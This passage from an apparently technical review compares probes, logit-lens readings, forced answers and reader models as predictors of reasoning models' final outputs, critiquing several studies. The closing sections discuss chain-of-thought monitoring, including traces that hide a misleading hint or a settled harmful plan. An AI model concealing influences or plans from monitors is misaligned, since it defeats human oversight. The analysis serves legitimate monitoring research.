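These results show that w influences the answer, but the push continued while the model wrote its trace, and the false claim about Messi may have helped produce the wrong answer. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the answer was fixed before the trace began. The effect may also be weaker in reasoning models. In the one the researchers tested, pushing along either w or the control directions changed few answers.

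### Answers computed during the trace

Kudo and colleagues reached a different result with problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", in which all the values were single digits. Three worked examples taught the models to write out each step, and they then solved nearly every problem. The researchers trained probes on 10,000 problems to predict the correct value of each variable, and tested them on 2,000 problems that contained none of the same sums. Using correct values as labels instead of the models' final outputs made little difference, because the two almost always matched.

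For Qwen 2.5-7B, the best probe before the trace found the value of A in only 18% of problems, while the best probe during the trace found it in all of them. For B, which needs just one addition, the figures were 51% and 100%. Eight other models with 3 to 34 billion parameters gave similar results for A, with 18–26% before the trace and at least 93% during it. Accuracy usually rose only a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

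The probes rarely found values that the model didn't need. When Kudo and colleagues added an irrelevant equation for C, the probes' accuracy for C never passed 44%. They also swapped activations between runs on different problems. Swaps within the trace could change the final answer, but swaps in the question after the trace was complete did not. They conclude that the trace faithfully reflects how the model computes its answer.

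Errors by Llama 3.2-3B suggest a possible source of conflicts. The probe had often returned the correct value for B before the model wrote a wrong one. At that point, this was a silence case for a partial result, because the trace had not yet given a value for B. If the probe still returned the correct value after the model wrote the wrong one, its output would conflict with the text.

Both sets of results can be true because the tasks differ. A model can often judge a social situation without reasoning, and a yes-or-no probe only has to separate two groups. In Kudo's problems, the model has to compute one sum before it can compute the next, and the answer can be any of ten digits. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found the weakest forecasts on logical deduction, the task most like multi-step arithmetic among those it tested. But how much reasoning helps doesn't fully explain the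 difference, since it helped almost as much on the sport questions, where the forecasts were much better.

A failed probe is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Kudo's probes were linear and read one token at a time, so they could have missed an answer spread over several tokens or stored in a nonlinear form.

### Comparing the logit lens with the text

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* compares the logit lens with the text at every step across nine open models and seven benchmarks. Three of the models are R1 distillations, and each has a Qwen 2.5 counterpart of the same size and architecture.

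Let b_t be 1 if the lens gives the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3 after step t, and 0 otherwise. Let c_t be 1 if the correct answer, or a variant in another format, has appeared anywhere in the trace so far. Over T steps, Belief-CoT Agreement is

BCA = (1/T) × Σ 1[b_t = c_t]

The average was 61.9%. Results depended more on the benchmark than on the model, and individual results ranged from 4% for Qwen 2.5-32B on ProsQA, a test of finding paths through a graph, to 92% for the 7-billion-parameter R1 model on MMLU-Pro.

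Both signals concern only the correct answer, so BCA can't identify conflicts. The correct answer to the lamp problem is 14, and the measure would treat several possible situations like this:

| Stated answer | Answer the lens favours | BCA records | Kind of case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 14 | Mismatch | Silence |
| 12 | 14 | Mismatch | Conflict |
| 12 | 10 | Agreement | Conflict |
| 12, after an earlier 14 | 14 | Agreement | Conflict |
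| 12 | 12 | Agreement | Neither |

High agreement may also mean that the correct answer never came up. Llama 3.1 8B got none of 40 GPQA-Diamond questions right in one of the paper's tests, yet its BCA on that benchmark was 78%. Much of that agreement probably comes from steps where both signals were 0.

The text signal is a string search, so it has the usual weaknesses of text matching. For example, if the correct answer is one of the names in the question, a trace that repeats the question may set c_t to 1 at once. The lens has limits too. In one of the paper's examples, a model derives a minimum value of 16 at one step, but the lens gives 16 a probability of 0.00. The probability becomes 1.00 at the next step, where the model writes "Therefore, the minimum value is 16." The paper acknowledges that the lens may track when the model writes an answer rather than whether it knows the solution.

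The tuned lens, which adds a trained correction at each layer, agreed with the logit lens on at least 99% of steps. Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a new prompt and has the model put it into words, agreed on about 75%. In nearly all the remaining steps, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens did not. Judged against Patchscopes, the logit lens therefore rarely gives false alarms but may detect an answer late.

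The results also barely changed when the threshold varied between 0.1 and 0.5. But agreement in that check averaged about 56% across eight of the models, compared with 63% for the same eight in the main results.

The paper reports that reasoning improved accuracy most where BCA was lowest, with a correlation of −0.42. Without the ProsQA benchmark, the correlation is +0.09.

### The five kinds of mismatch

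The team sorted 168,302 mismatch events into five overlapping types.

| Type | What triggers it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulated step | Mismatch while the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 | 58.0% |
| Hidden reasoning | Large change in the lens probability with no change in the text signal | 19.9% |
| Contradictory state | Mismatch with high confidence | 15.5% |
| Silent error correction | Several mismatches, then agreement without a written revision | 5.2% |
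| Premature convergence | Lens reaches the answer at least two steps before the text | 1.4% |

The paper interprets confabulated steps as text written after the model has settled its answer, but the definition requires only a mismatch and a stable probability. A step therefore also qualifies in the opposite case, where the correct answer is already in the text and the lens probability stays near zero.

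About 85% of confabulated steps come from traces without premature convergence. If such a trace contains the correct answer, the lens was at most one step ahead of the text. Long runs of confabulated steps must then either occur after the answer appeared in the text or come from traces in which the string search never found it. In a follow-up on 1,704 confabulated steps, the lens stayed above its threshold throughout, but the follow-up covered less than 2% of all such steps. The answer also never changed during these steps, which is unsurprising because the definition selects steps with almost no change.

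The paper's definition of "contradictory states" covers more than conflict cases. It requires high-confidence disagreement with a signal that shows only whether the correct answer has appeared, so a trace that has stated no answer can qualify as easily as one that has stated a wrong answer. One of the paper's examples is a conflict case, in which Qwen 3.5 9B's trace endorses option C on a science question while the lens gives option B a probability of 0.72.

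Most contradictory states are probably silence cases. Across 12,004 traces, their severity correlated at 0.937 with the severity of premature convergence, in which the lens reaches the correct answer before the text does. Some conflicts also fall under other types, such as confabulated steps. In one example, the lens gives the correct option at least 0.89 throughout while Llama 3.1 8B calculates a speed of 0.5 m/s instead of 1.58 m/s.

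Contradictory states rose from 7.1% of mismatches in Qwen 2.5-32B to 28.9% in its R1 counterpart. The paper treats this as a change in what a monitor has to detect, with more disagreement between the trace and the internal answer. But the R1 model also had the highest rate of premature convergence of any model, at 44% of traces, so the increase may largely reflect the lens finding answers earlier relative to the text. Confabulated steps fell from 57.6% to 37.4% of mismatches, mainly because the total number of mismatches rose by almost half. The number of confabulated steps hardly changed, from 10,096 to 9,674.

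Separating the two kinds of case would require knowing the most recent answer stated in the trace and the lens's top-ranked answer at each flagged step. Only the correct answer was recorded for the trace and the lens, so the rise to 28.9% can't be used to estimate how often traces and activations conflict.

### Ablation, truncation and corruption

The team tested whether the answer signal affects the output by removing it from the activations. With d as the output-matrix direction for the correct answer's token, scaled to length 1, they replaced h with

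h − α(h · d)d

Setting α to 1 removes the component along d, and larger values reverse it. They tried 1, 3, 5 and 10, and reported the value that changed the answer's probability most. The largest effect was in the 32-billion-parameter R1 model on ProsQA, where 11 of 20 answers (55%) switched between right and wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, no setting changed more than 10% of answers.

At the higher strengths the model sometimes repeated fragments of the answer word, so some of the switches reflect damaged output. The reported results don't compare d with a random direction. Since the model also uses d to write the answer word, weakening d should make that word less likely even if the model had not settled on an answer earlier.

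In the truncation test, the researchers cut traces at a confabulated step and forced the model to answer. Accuracy was 7.8 percentage points higher than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than after a cut one or two steps away. The gain over nearby cuts was 8.0 points on a logical deduction test and close to zero on MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond. They infer that the later text is often unnecessary. However, they had chosen the confabulated step at which the logit lens gave the correct answer its highest probability, so a forced answer was more likely to be correct there anyway. The result does show that the logit lens and forced answers are related.

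For contradictory states, cutting at the flagged step lowered accuracy by 5.3 points. Only 38 traces qualified, too few to distinguish the drop from chance.

In another test, the team replaced the text of one step with text from another problem and kept the rest of the trace. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points when they replaced a confabulated step, and by about 2 points when they replaced a nearby or random one. The paper concludes that the model actively ignores confabulated steps. But replacing any single step did little harm, and Garcia's experiments showed that a model given the rest of the trace can often copy a stated answer from it.

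### Judges with more than the text

The paper also argues that people and models who read only the trace miss most post-commitment text. Three language models each classified 300 cases. Their labels largely agreed, but the majority label matched the automatic label in only 24% of cases. The models labeled cases as premature convergence 82% of the time, while the most common automatic label was confabulated steps.

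The main text describes these judges as seeing only the trace, but according to the appendix they also received summary signals from the measurement pipeline, so the test doesn't show what judges can detect from the trace alone. The label they chose most often also means that the model settled on its answer before stating it in the trace, so they did not mistake these traces for ordinary reasoning. Much of the disagreement may arise because each judge gave one label to a whole case while the automatic method labelled every step, and a single early commitment can produce dozens of confabulated steps.

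## Which reading best predicts the final output

Forced answers can be partial results or copies, reader models can solve the problem themselves, and trained heads learn whatever their labels contain. To find out which reading to rely on, researchers have to compare several readings of the same prefixes with the final output. *Reasoning Theater*, by Boppana and colleagues, is the main direct comparison so far and uses a forced answer, a reader model and a trained probe.

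### Three readings of the same prefixes

The main models were DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond and from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a broad test of academic and professional knowledge. Every question has four options, so a random guess matches the final output about a quarter of the time. After removing faulty questions, the team had 5,280 from MMLU-Redux and set aside 528 of them for testing.

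They forced an answer from R1 by closing the trace and supplying the start of a structured answer, as Datta and colleagues did. They then compared the probabilities of the four option letters.

The reader was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the question, the options and the prefix. Under its prompt, it had to name the option the model was most likely to end up choosing, without solving the question. It had to treat discussion of an option as neutral, look for phrases such as "this seems correct", and return "N/A" if the text gave no clear direction.

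Boppana and colleagues used the pooled probes described in the previous section. They trained one for each layer on MMLU-Redux traces and reported the layer that did best. They used the same probes on GPQA-Diamond because further training on about 20 of its questions raised accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points.

Each probe's score was its accuracy averaged over all positions for each question, then over all questions. R1's best probe matched the final output 87.98% of the time on MMLU-Redux and 67.8% on GPQA-Diamond. The best GPT-OSS probe reached 50.7% on GPQA-Diamond.

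The 87.98% average includes late positions, where the trace has probably stated an answer already, but those positions alone can't explain it. Even if the probe was always right in the second half of the trace, it would still have averaged about 76% in the first half.

Boppana and colleagues ran two controls on MMLU-Redux. A linear probe that reads one token scored only 31.85%, and a pooled probe trained on random labels scored 28.24%. They take the second result as evidence that the ordinary probe reads out information the model already has rather than computing the answer itself. But a probe trained on random labels learns nothing that applies to new questions, so it would score near chance however much computation the ordinary probe did.

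The single-token probe's failure also doesn't rule out probes that read one fixed position, because that probe had to work at any position in a long trace. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, found that linear probes can predict a model's answer when they always read the last token before the reasoning.

### Accuracy along the trace

On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final output well from the start of the trace. The reader started far behind but caught up quickly. On GPQA-Diamond, all three predicted the final output poorly at first and improved at similar rates, with the probe and the forced answer somewhat ahead.

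Boppana and colleagues call a trace performative when the model goes on writing as if it were still deciding after it has settled on an answer. To measure this, they fitted a smooth curve to each method's accuracy and compared the slopes at every 5% of the trace:

gap measure = |slope of probe accuracy − slope of reader accuracy|

They calculated the same measure with the forced answer in place of the probe.

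| Model and test | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

If position in the trace runs from 0 to 1, a curve's average slope equals its total rise, so the 0.417 means the reader's accuracy rose about 42 percentage points more than the probe's.

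If a probe is 30 points more accurate than the reader at every position, the two accuracies have the same slope and the measure is zero, even though the text is a much worse guide throughout. In their online summary, Boppana and colleagues instead define performativity as the difference in accuracy at a given position, which would be 30 points for the same probe. The 0.012 for R1 on GPQA-Diamond therefore shows that the two readings improved at nearly the same rate, but they may not have been equally accurate.

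The contrast between the tests is also much clearer for R1 than for GPT-OSS-120B, whose measure on GPQA-Diamond is still about half its value on MMLU-Redux.

Traces vary widely around these averages. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence in one option was at least 90% throughout. The other traces contained about twice as many changes of course per paragraph, such as reconsidering an option or backtracking.

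High confidence partway through a trace can be wrong. For a question about Python 3, the probe first favoured option B, which follows the rules of Python 2, and reached 90% confidence after the trace had gone through every option. At step 38, the trace reached the difference between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to C, so a prediction of the final output based on the 90% reading would have been wrong.

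### What the "N/A" option does to the reader

Plotting the reader's accuracy requires a rule for scoring "N/A", and the paper doesn't give one. The choice of rule can change whether the reader or the probe looks more accurate. Suppose that a tenth of the way through 100 traces, the reader returns "N/A" for 80 and names an option for 20, of which 18 match the final output. The probe matches in 80 of the 100. The reader's accuracy is then 18% if "N/A" counts as wrong, but 90% if those traces are left out of its score.

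| How "N/A" counts | Reader's accuracy | Probe's lead |
|---|---|---|
| As wrong | 18% | 62 points |
| As a one-in-four guess | 38% | 42 points |
| Left out | 90% | Depends on the probe's accuracy on the same 20 traces |

If both methods end at 97%, the gap measure would be 0.62 under the first rule and 0.42 under the second. The scoring rule alone can therefore change the result about as much as changing the model does.

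The published curves fit the first two rules better, because the reader starts low and then rises. The paper describes all three methods as starting around chance on GPQA-Diamond. A reader whose many "N/A" replies count as wrong should instead start near zero, but the description may be imprecise.

The prompt probably also makes the reader reply "N/A" more often than the text requires. It includes the instruction "It is better to be cautious and return "N/A" than to guess too early." A reader with weak but useful evidence of the model's choice would then reply "N/A", while the probe and the forced answer always name an option. Nobody has run the same reader without the "N/A" option, so it is unknown how much of the lag comes from the prompt.

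Removing the option would create another problem, because the reader could then predict many of R1's outputs by solving easy questions itself. The probe already benefits from easy questions because R1's activations reflect everything R1 has computed from the question, and this may explain some of the probe's early lead. A different model's answer to the question alone would be a useful baseline, but Boppana and colleagues don't report one.

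The "N/A" option is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two tests. The reader used the same prompt on both, and forced answers, which don't depend on the reader, started high on MMLU-Redux and low on GPQA-Diamond. The option does affect the size of the reader's lag, much of which presumably comes from silence cases.

### What the probe gains from its training

The probe has an advantage over the other two readings because Boppana and colleagues trained it on the same target they scored it on. The forced answer is what the model outputs when it has to answer immediately, and nobody adjusted it to predict the model's later answer.

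A head trained on the right target may not learn to read a decision. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested whether trained heads detect the final answer or only the candidate the model is about to name. They trained two heads on the activation at the token just before a trace first names a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer.

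On an artificial reasoning task with several candidates, the first head predicted the next candidate correctly 96.6% of the time for Qwen3.5-4B, compared with a chance level of 23.4%. The second head predicted the final answer correctly 22.1% of the time, barely above its chance level of 18.6%. Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer.

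The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The head for Qwen3.5-4B identified the answer 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion, 85.7% of the time one token before, and 38.9% of the time two tokens after. A single-token head that looks accurate near the end of a trace may therefore be detecting the next word.

Han and colleagues found the opposite in a setting much closer to Boppana's. With Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, they used a head that pools all positions in the trace so far. It could decode both targets, but its accuracy above chance was about 40 points higher for the final answer than for the next candidate. The model, task, positions and type of head all differed between the two settings, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. The result still makes it less likely that Boppana's pooled probe on MMLU-Redux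 was only predicting the next option mentioned in the trace.

The probe's confidence can also be used to stop reasoning early. When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's answer, they used 67.7% fewer tokens on MMLU-Redux and kept 96.7% of the original accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, they used 33.4% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. The results for GPT-OSS-120B were slightly worse, and its probe was overconfident on GPQA-Diamond. These accuracy figures measure how often the probe's answer was correct, not how often it matched the final output.

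### When the probe and the forced answer disagree

Two readings can have nearly the same accuracy and still fail on different questions. Boppana and colleagues therefore also checked whether the probe or the forced answer was right when the two differed.

| Model and test | More often right when they differ | Over the trace |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | Forced answer, at the start | The advantage shrinks |
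| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer, slightly | Both are wrong in 40% of cases at the start |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Redux | Probe | Less smooth, because the traces are shorter |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | Forced answer | Both are wrong more often than either is right until the end |

The forced answer predicted the final output better than the probe in three of the four comparisons, although only the probe was trained to predict it. On GPQA-Diamond, this may be because the probe was trained on a different test, as the paper suggests for GPT-OSS-120B. That doesn't explain R1's result on MMLU-Redux. A forced answer has other advantages there, since it draws on every layer of the model and on the extra computation the model does while processing the forcing words.

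GPT-OSS-120B may do worse on MMLU-Redux because it responds badly to forcing. In Wang and Zhu's tests, its early forced answers on GPQA-Diamond did no better than random guesses.

The 40% figure for R1 also shows that the methods didn't start at chance on GPQA-Diamond. If both methods are wrong in 40% of cases, at least one is right in the other 60%, so their accuracies must add up to at least 60%. Two methods at chance, 25% each, would add up to only 50%.

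In this analysis, Boppana and colleagues compared two ways of extracting an answer, but they didn't separately score the last stated answer as a predictor. Their reader was asked for a forecast, so it could ignore a stated answer if the text began to cast doubt on it, or name an answer that the text only hinted at.

### Scoring the stated answer against the forced answer

To compare the two readings directly, a researcher could, for example, collect 1,000 prefixes in which the trace has stated an answer, force an answer at each, and compare the stated and forced answers with the final output.

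| | Prefixes | Stated answer matches | Forced answer matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings agree | 900 | 880 | 880 |
| Readings conflict | 100 | 55 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 935 (93.5%) | 910 (91.0%) |

In the remaining 15 conflicts, the final output is a third answer. When the two readings conflict, the stated answer is the better guide because it matches the final output nearly twice as often as the extracted answer does, even though their overall scores are close (93.5% and 91.0%).

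The overall scores hide this because the readings can't differ in accuracy where they agree. Let c be the share of prefixes with a conflict, and let s and f be the shares of conflicts in which the stated and the forced answer match the final output. Then

accuracy of stated answer − accuracy of forced answer = c(s − f)

In the example, the overall difference is 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.30), or 2.5 points. It cannot exceed the conflict rate. If conflicts occur at 0.5% of prefixes, the upper figure from Kang and colleagues' cut traces, the two scores differ by at most half a point, even if one reading matches the final output in every conflict.

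Including prefixes with no stated answer can reverse the ranking. Suppose the researcher adds 1,000 such prefixes, and the forced answer matches the final output in 600 of them. If a missing answer counts as wrong, the stated answer now scores 46.8% and the forced answer 75.5%, even though the forced answer still predicts the final output less well on prefixes where both readings are available.

The comparison also needs enough conflicts to show which reading predicts better. In the example, exactly one reading is right in 85 conflicts, and in 55 of those it is the stated answer. If the two readings were equally good, the stated answer would be right in about 42 and rarely in more than 52, so 55 is reasonable evidence of a real difference. At a conflict rate of 0.5%, a researcher would need 20,000 prefixes to find 100 conflicts. They would need more if many prefixes came from the same traces,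 because neighbouring prefixes tend to share the same conflict.

### Forecasts with open-ended answers

Readings often match the final output by chance when there are four options, but this is less of a problem with open-ended answers. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 32B, a model trained to forecast news events. A typical question is where a court hearing will take place, and the model replies with a few words and a probability.

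They forced a forecast by giving the model an empty reasoning section and the opening of an answer. Every forced answer therefore came before any reasoning, which makes all of these silence cases. They ran each question ten times this way and ten times letting the model reason freely.

The forced answer matched the most common free answer on 67% of the test questions. On two sets of questions unlike the training data, it matched on 64% and 56%. The paper describes forcing as a "near-exact proxy" for the model's committed answer and confidence, but this seems inconsistent with the two answers differing on a third of questions or more.

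Part of the explanation is a correlation of 0.982 that the paper reports nearby. The correlation is between two measurements of the *forced* answers, one made by calculating their probabilities directly and the other by sampling them many times. The close match shows that the direct calculation, which takes less compute, is a good substitute for sampling forced answers, but it provides no evidence about the answers the model gives after reasoning.

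The claim about confidence has better support. The probabilities the model stated with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90 on the test questions, and 0.87 and 0.78 on the other two sets. Forcing therefore seems to predict the model's confidence better than it predicts its answer.

Comparing accuracy also understates how often the two kinds of answer differ. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points on the test questions. In a related test, reasoning corrected 4% of wrong forced answers and left 72% unchanged. The remaining 24% presumably changed to another wrong answer. These changes don't affect accuracy, but in each case the forced answer failed to predict the final output.

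The 67% probably also overstates how well a forced answer predicts a single run, because it is based on the most common of ten free answers. For a smaller model in the same family, Sarfati and colleagues found that the share of runs giving the most common answer fell from 66% to 30% as they raised the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. If the larger model varies as much, a forced answer that always matched its most common answer would still often differ from the output of a single run.

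The forced answers do indicate which questions are worth reasoning about. Sarfati and colleagues sorted the questions into thirds by how widely probability was spread across the forced answers. Accuracy with reasoning was 56% in the third with the least spread and 13% in the third with the most. Using a simple classifier based on such signals to decide when to skip reasoning saved 30–47% of tokens with no measurable loss of accuracy.

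### Right forced answers before wrong final outputs

A forced answer can also mispredict the final output by being right when the final output is wrong. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They forced an answer before any reasoning and after every line of each trace, using a suffix that begins "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem." They counted a trace as "harmful overthinking" if any forced answer was right but the final output was wrong.

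Most of their experiments used models that reason about images, but they also tested two language models on text. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Model and test | Final output right | At least one forced answer right | Right forced answer, wrong output | Share of wrong outputs with an earlier right forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 55.8% | 77.9% | 22.1% | 50% |
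| Qwen3, AIME 2025 | 58.3% | 91.7% | 33.3% | 80% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 64.4% | 84.7% | 20.3% | 57% |
| InternS1, AIME 2025 | 38.9% | 72.2% | 33.3% | 55% |

The researchers interpret these cases as ones where models solve the problem, then abandon the correct answer as they continue reasoning. On GPQA, many of these cases could be due to luck. Qwen3's traces there average about 125 lines, so an unsure model has many chances to name the right option. Five independent guesses among four options would include the right one 76% of the time.

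Caldarella and colleagues reply that the problem is more common without answer options. Among solved questions in the image tests, the rate was 24% for free-form answers and 11% for multiple choice. This is evidence against luck as the whole explanation, although free-form questions may also be harder or produce longer traces. The AIME results are more convincing because the answers are whole numbers up to 999, which a model rarely guesses correctly. But AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so those percentages are imprecise.

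In one of the image examples, the question is which population would fall if gulls disappeared. When forced to answer early, the model answers krill, which is correct. Its final output is herring, even though herring would increase according to the explanation in the trace.

The team also found that after the first correct forced answer, the probability of still being correct fell quickly and levelled off at about 20% after roughly 100 more lines. But only long traces have that many more lines, and models tend to write long traces on problems they find difficult. Easy problems whose traces end soon after the first correct answer are therefore missing from the later part of the curve.

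Waiting for the forced answer to repeat before stopping didn't help. Across the image models, stopping after five matching answers lowered accuracy from 66.5% to 64.3%, and stopping after two lowered it to 63.2%. The paper also reports that stopping after five raised the rate of harmful overthinking from 10.1% to 18.4%. These figures can't all describe the same traces, because they imply that the share of questions with at least one right forced answer (accuracy plus the harmful rate) rose from 76.6% to 82.7%, and cutting a trace short can't increase that share.

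The first right forced answer is easy to overrate as a predictor of the final output. Caldarella and colleagues could identify it only because they knew the correct answer, while an observer who doesn't know it sees only a series of forced answers that may change again. They also didn't record what the trace had stated at each cut. On the image tests, the first right forced answer often came before any reasoning, when the trace had not yet stated an answer, but some that came later may have contradicted an answer in the text.

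### Position, difficulty and model size

Early in a trace, the prediction usually has to come from a forced answer or a pooled probe, because the text hasn't stated an answer yet. Later, the forced answer can become less accurate than the probe. Boppana and colleagues also tested four smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. In the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the forced answer was about as accurate as the probe in the first half of MMLU-Redux traces. In the second half, the forced answer became less accurate while the probe improved.

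Boppana and colleagues suggest that a forced answer late in the trace depends too much on what the model is considering at that moment. If the trace is cut while the model is checking option C, the forced answer may be C even though the model would have later rejected it. Copying a prominent answer may not fully explain this, since in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* a model followed a wrong answer swapped into its reasoning text only about 6–8% of the time. The words used to force an answer could also suit the full R1 better than the smaller models, which are less used to having their reasoning cut off.

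The probe's average accuracy on MMLU-Redux rose with model size.

| Model | Probe's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| R1 distilled, 1.5B | 55.4% |
| R1 distilled, 7B | 64.5% |
| R1 distilled, 14B | 71.8% |
| R1 distilled, 32B | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 671B | 88.0% |

A larger model encodes more of the answers before it starts to reason, so a probe can find more of them early. Forced answers also improved relative to the probe as the models grew. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the probe predicted the final output much better than either the forced answer or the reader throughout. But probe training was unstable for some of these models, and it produced no usable probe for most layers of the 14-billion-parameter one. Differences between neighbouring sizes may therefore reflect probe training as much as the model.

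Difficulty has the opposite effect. Early readings are less predictive when the model can't answer a question without reasoning, because there is little of the answer to detect yet. But difficulty is hard to separate from the type of task. MMLU-Redux mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond requires several steps of reasoning, and results might differ between hard recall questions and hard calculations.

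The pattern also varies between models. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, agreement between the logit lens and the text ranged from 70% to 81% across the nine models on GPQA-Diamond, but from 13% to 92% on MMLU-Pro. This agreement is a weak measure, but the wide range on MMLU-Pro suggests that R1's results on MMLU-Redux may not apply to every model on knowledge questions.

### Silence cases and conflict cases

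In silence cases, the evidence favours the forced answer or a pooled probe over the text, because the text contains no answer. On multiple-choice recall questions, both methods predict a large model's final output well from the start. Which predicts better depends on the model, but forcing needs no training data. For open-ended forecasts, an answer forced before reasoning differs from the model's usual answer on at least a third of questions. For problems that need a long calculation, an early forced answer is often only a guess or a partial result.

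No published study has compared stated and forced answers with the final output at the prefixes where the two answers conflict. Adewuyi and colleagues found 25 conflicts in clinical runs, but those runs can't be used for this comparison because they produced no usable final output.

The late fall in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models indirectly suggests that when the stated and forced answers conflict near the end of a trace, the stated answer better predicts the final output. By then, the text has usually stated an answer, and that answer usually matches the final output. So many of the forced answers that differ from the final output at that point probably also differ from a stated answer that matches it.

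The general reliability of stated answers gives only limited support to the same conclusion, because conflicts are not typical prefixes. Later candidates in a trace repeat the one before them more than 90% of the time. But if the last stated answer matches the final output at 97% of prefixes and conflicts make up 3%, the stated answer could be wrong in every conflict. A forced answer that differs from the text may be a side effect of cutting the trace short, or an early sign that the model is about to correct itself, and the overall match rate can't show which.

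## What a gap means for monitoring the reasoning trace

A gap between the trace and another reading can have several explanations, and each makes a prediction that a further test can check.

### Telling the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | Most useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction error | The gap disappears when someone reads the passage by hand or rewords the request for an answer | Another suffix |
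| Unfinished computation | Forced answers change from cut to cut and settle as the trace grows | A later prefix |
| Tentative statement taken as firm | Many continuations check the stated answer and end in a different one | Free continuations |
| Text written after the model settled on an answer | Forced answers stay the same from an early cut onwards and match the final output | Earlier and later prefixes |
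| Trace that doesn't drive the output | Changing the stated answer or the steps leaves the output the same | Editing the trace |

Suppose a person confirms that the answer written in the lamp trace is 12, but the forced answer is 14 with several suffixes and at several later cuts. Then neither an extraction error nor unfinished computation is likely to explain the gap.

Letting the model continue its reasoning freely can then show how firm the 12 was. If it rechecks the count and ends with 14 in most continuations, the 12 was tentative however it was worded, and the correction will appear in the text. If nearly all continuations end with 12, the 14 appears only when the answer is forced. The most troubling result would be a trace that repeats 12 to the end, followed by a final output of 14 with no explanation.

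Editing the stated answer can't always distinguish between the last two explanations in the table. If the model reached its answer in the first paragraph, changing the tenth may have no effect, which is also what would happen if the trace were irrelevant. Editing the first paragraph is more informative. Even then, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the trace is irrelevant, because the model may detect the edit and redo the calculation, as GPT-OSS-20B often did in the addition problems of Kang, Musker and colleagues.

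None of these tests identifies what produced the answer. To identify the cause, researchers have to change the suspected one, for example by removing a hint from the question. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes intervention evaluations, which test whether a monitor can find evidence that such a change influenced the model. The paper also notes that a trace can be useful evidence for a monitor without being a faithful explanation of the answer.

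### Which gaps should worry a monitor

Extraction errors and unfinished computation are problems with the extracted answer. A tentative statement misleads only a reader who takes it as firm. A monitor who reads to the end of the trace still gets an answer that is stated late and the reasons for it, so a late statement is not by itself concealment.

Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model may state its answer late without any motive to hide it. They draw on the philosopher Paul Grice, who described cooperative speakers as relevant, truthful, clear and no wordier than necessary. Training rewards reasoning models mainly for their final answers. Relevance and accuracy usually help a model earn that reward, but brevity and clarity don't, so traces tend to stay on topic but run long and state their conclusions late.

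Redundant text limits what a monitor can infer from how careful a trace looks. On one history question, R1's trace went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence in its answer stayed above 90%. A monitor shouldn't count those passes as three independent checks.

Timing matters more when the model is an agent that can send emails or change files. For monitoring, the reason for an action then needs to appear in the trace before the agent takes that action. This is more important than how many paragraphs the text lags behind a probe.

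A model that can settle on an answer without writing it down might settle on a harmful plan the same way. Early readings are evidence of that ability, but not that the model used it to hide something in a given run. There is more reason for concern when the output depends on something the trace never mentions, or departs from the last stated answer without explanation. A conflict case therefore deserves a closer look than a silence case, because the text contains a claim that could be misleading.

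### Answers and the influences behind them

Suppose the lamp question comes with a note that reads "answer key: 12", and the model takes its answer from the note.

| | Trace mentions the note | Trace never mentions the note |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answer is 12 before the trace states one | Silence case, influence disclosed | Silence case, influence undisclosed |
| Trace states 12 in its first sentence | No gap, influence disclosed | No gap, influence undisclosed |

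Comparing answers can distinguish the rows of this table but not its columns. The bottom right case is the most important one for a monitor to find, but it has no answer gap.

Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, studied disclosure directly. Twelve open-weight models answered 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer key obtained without authorisation. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong option that the hint recommended. Young then searched the trace and final output of each of these responses for keywords related to the hint.

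| | Output mentions hint | Output omits hint |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Trace omits hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

The paper's headline figure is the 55.4%, but in those cases the trace is more open than the output. Someone who reads traces should be more concerned about the 12.2% of cases in which the trace contained no keyword.

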